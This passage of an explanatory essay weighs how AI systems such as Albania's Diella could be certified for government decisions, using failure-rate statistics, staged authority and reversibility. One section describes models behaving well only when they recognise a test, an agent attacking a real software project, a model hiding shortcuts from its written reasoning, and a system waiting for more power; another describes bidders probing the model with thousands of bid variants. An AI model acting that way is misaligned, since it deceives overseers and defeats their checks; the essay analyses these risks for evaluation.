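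Certification would also require comparing the system with a credible alternative. For Diella, this might be the existing commission using ordinary software to check documents, and the fairest comparison would assign tenders by lottery. Suppose 200 tenders go to the AI system and 200 to the commission, and the prices paid, as percentages of the engineers' estimates, have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. The trial would probably detect a saving of 6 points but would usually miss one of 3.

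### How many clean decisions it takes

A few hundred tenders may be enough to measure an average saving, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes n independent decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record. For example, after 300 decisions without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

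Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure. A head of government who makes 20 major decisions a year would need 1,500 years to make that many. A single failure would raise the number required to about 47,000.

A system can do more harm than good and still look excellent for a long time. Suppose each decision brings a benefit of 1 unit, but one in 10,000 causes a disaster that costs 50,000 units. On average, the system loses about 4 units per decision. Yet it has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 decisions without a disaster, in which case its record would contain only benefits.

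Engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that requirements for critical software are often beyond what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software meets them. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours had prompted the paper. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

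Littlewood and Strigini also showed that past success supports only modest predictions. Someone who has watched a system run for ten years without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect about an even chance of another ten failure-free years.

Other kinds of evidence can provide only limited help. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its specification, but nobody has written a specification for good government. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, concluded that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software was in operation.

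Limiting the damage from failures is often easier than proving that they are rare. If a system can award at most 500 contracts a year, each worth no more than €50,000, it can't waste more than €25 million a year, even if every contract is a mistake. Limits like these work for road repairs but not for decisions about war, where a single mistake can be catastrophic.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand officials

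Copies of an AI system share the same training and therefore many of the same weaknesses, so their decisions are not independent. This limits how much testing a thousand copies can shorten the 1,500 years, even though they could make 30,000 test decisions in an afternoon.

If the outcomes of any two decisions have a correlation of r, n decisions provide only as much information about the success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 1,000 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. If the system succeeded 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about ±29 percentage points, instead of ±3 if the decisions were independent. Running more copies would hardly help, because even a million decisions with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones.

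Varying the tests would help more. An examiner could choose tenders from different years, regions and industries, so that one blind spot would be less likely to affect them all. Some correlation would remain, since an AI that misunderstands how companies hide their owners could make errors in every region.

Running the same case many times is still useful for some questions. An examiner can give the system the same bid 1,000 times, changing only the owner's name, and check whether the minister's cousin gets better treatment. This test wouldn't work on a human official, who would soon notice that the bids were the same.

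Unfortunately, bidders can use the same method. A company with access to the model could try 10,000 versions of its bid and submit the one that scores best. If one wording in 10,000 fools the system, a company that tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding one that does. The failure rate on ordinary bids is therefore a poor guide to how the system will cope with people trying to exploit it.

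### When a new version replaces the old one

AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and a new version may behave differently from the certified one. A finance minister's abilities can change too, but usually not so suddenly. Even if the model stays the same, new instructions or access to a new database can change what it does.

Suppose a certified system fails once in 10,000 decisions, and an update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that raises the failure rate to 1%. The expected failure rate after the update is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the certified rate. If the new version makes 300 decisions without failing in retesting, the expected rate drops to about 1.3 in 10,000, because a version with the fault would probably have failed by then.

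Those 300 decisions would be much less likely to expose a fault that appears only in, for example, a banking crisis. A government could avoid this problem by freezing the certified version, but a frozen model would gradually go out of date and might keep security flaws that attackers had learned to exploit. A certificate should specify the exact version, its instructions and data sources, and which changes require a new trial.

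### Good behaviour during a test

A system may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. It would misbehave about once in 1,000 tests, but about ten times in 1,000 real uses.

Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by using real cases and slipping test cases into ordinary work without notice, much as Bevan and Hood wanted hospital inspections to be unpredictable. But more capable models may also become better at telling tests from ordinary work. Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for watching what it does. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which an AI agent had attacked a real software project. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person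 didn't reduce the attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test, which makes it hard to know how much their conduct had improved.

A model's written reasoning can mislead examiners too. Google reported the same month that, during training, it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. The model mentioned them less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. An examiner who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had become more honest.

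Good results don't reveal a system's aims either. A system may be waiting for more power before it misbehaves, as may a politician with a spotless record in minor office. If such a system and an honest one are both certain to behave well in a junior role, even 30,000 clean decisions in that role don't help us tell which one we have. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, which they can't do with a politician, but their methods are still imperfect.

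### Moving from advice to authority in stages

Outside government, people at first used AI systems mainly to answer questions, but by 2026 many were also letting AI agents send emails, buy things and run software for them. A government could move a system from advice to action more cautiously, by giving it power in stages and checking its record at each stage.

At the advice stage, the system makes recommendations and officials decide. This stage can show whether the system's forecasts come true, and the best AI forecasters already do about as well as superforecasters. It can't show how the system would perform alone, because officials may reject its worst ideas. Officials may also approve everything without much thought. Evaluators could test for this by inserting 50 deliberately faulty recommendations among the real ones. If officials catch only ten, the system is already making most of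 the decisions, even if officials have the legal authority to make them.

The next stage is shadow decisions, in which the system records its choice in advance and officials decide without seeing it. Suppose the two agree on 900 of 1,000 tenders. The other 100 matter most for comparing them, but only the officials' choices take effect, so nobody learns how the system's choices would have turned out. Shadow decisions also can't show how bidders would respond to the system, since companies have no reason to study one that has no power over them.

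Giving the system narrow, reversible powers solves both problems. When the AI and the officials disagree about a contract, a lottery could decide whose choice takes effect. The value of the contracts would be capped, and an official could cancel an award within a month. Reviewers could then see the real outcomes of the AI's choices and compare them fairly with those of the officials' choices. Good results in simulated economies might qualify a system for such a trial, but they shouldn't exempt it from one. Reviewers would still be unsure how the system would behave once officials could no longer reverse its decisions, because a system with bad aims would have a strong reason to behave well until then.

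The only direct way to test how an AI system behaves with wider powers is to grant them. The decision to grant them therefore always depends partly on a guess that the system will keep behaving well when the stakes are higher. The decisions it makes with those powers are also fewer and harder to undo, so evidence accumulates more slowly while mistakes do more harm.

The powers may also become harder to take back. If the procurement commission stops judging bids for five years, its members will retire or lose practice, and the government will have nobody to replace the AI with. Leaving a randomly chosen tenth of tenders to the commission would keep its members in practice and allow their decisions to be compared with the AI's over time. The certificate should also expire automatically, so that officials have to justify renewing it rather than ending it.

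### The case for certification

No human ruler could meet most of these requirements. A new president has no record in the job, so the president's failure rate is unknown, and nobody can verify the president's motives. If an AI system must prove that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions while a politician only has to win an election, the rules will favour the politician regardless of which would govern better.

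It is still reasonable to hold AI to a stricter standard, though not an impossible one. A bad minister usually runs one ministry and eventually leaves office, whereas a government might use the same model in every ministry, so a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day.

Certification looks most promising for decisions that are frequent, similar and easy to reverse. A system that checks 30,000 bids a year could build a meaningful record in a year or two, depending on how correlated its errors are. Auditors would have to examine a random sample of its decisions, because a record with no known failures means little if nobody would have noticed them. Even a good record of checking bids would be almost no evidence that the system could manage a war.

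Refusing to certify AI systems wouldn't necessarily keep them out of government. Albania gave its chatbot, Diella, a ministerial title without first publishing a record of its decisions. A certification rule would have required the government to say what Diella was supposed to do and show that it could do it, which might have led to a more useful system.

### The case that no record could suffice

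Critics can reply that governing is not a fixed task, because much of a ruler's job is dealing with problems nobody foresaw. Examiners can't write a representative set of tests for such problems, and they can't choose a neutral standard either, as the comparison of Lee and Nehru showed.

A second argument is about responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". Even a perfect record wouldn't answer this objection, because it doesn't depend on how well the system will perform. People who lose their homes to a new road may want to question and punish whoever approved it, and they can't meaningfully do either to software.

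Albania has made Rama responsible for Diella, which at least gives voters someone to remove. But this also puts the prime minister in charge of a system meant to keep corruption out of his own government's contracts. Giving control to an independent auditor would reduce this conflict of interest, but voters would have less power over the auditor.

These objections matter much less for some powers than for others. Voters don't need to be able to remove a system that checks whether a company has paid its taxes, if an official can correct its mistakes and has to answer for them. The objections are far stronger against letting an AI system decide whether to go to war or whether to imprison the government's opponents. Nobody could collect 30,000 comparable cases for those decisions, and a government couldn't undo the worst mistakes.
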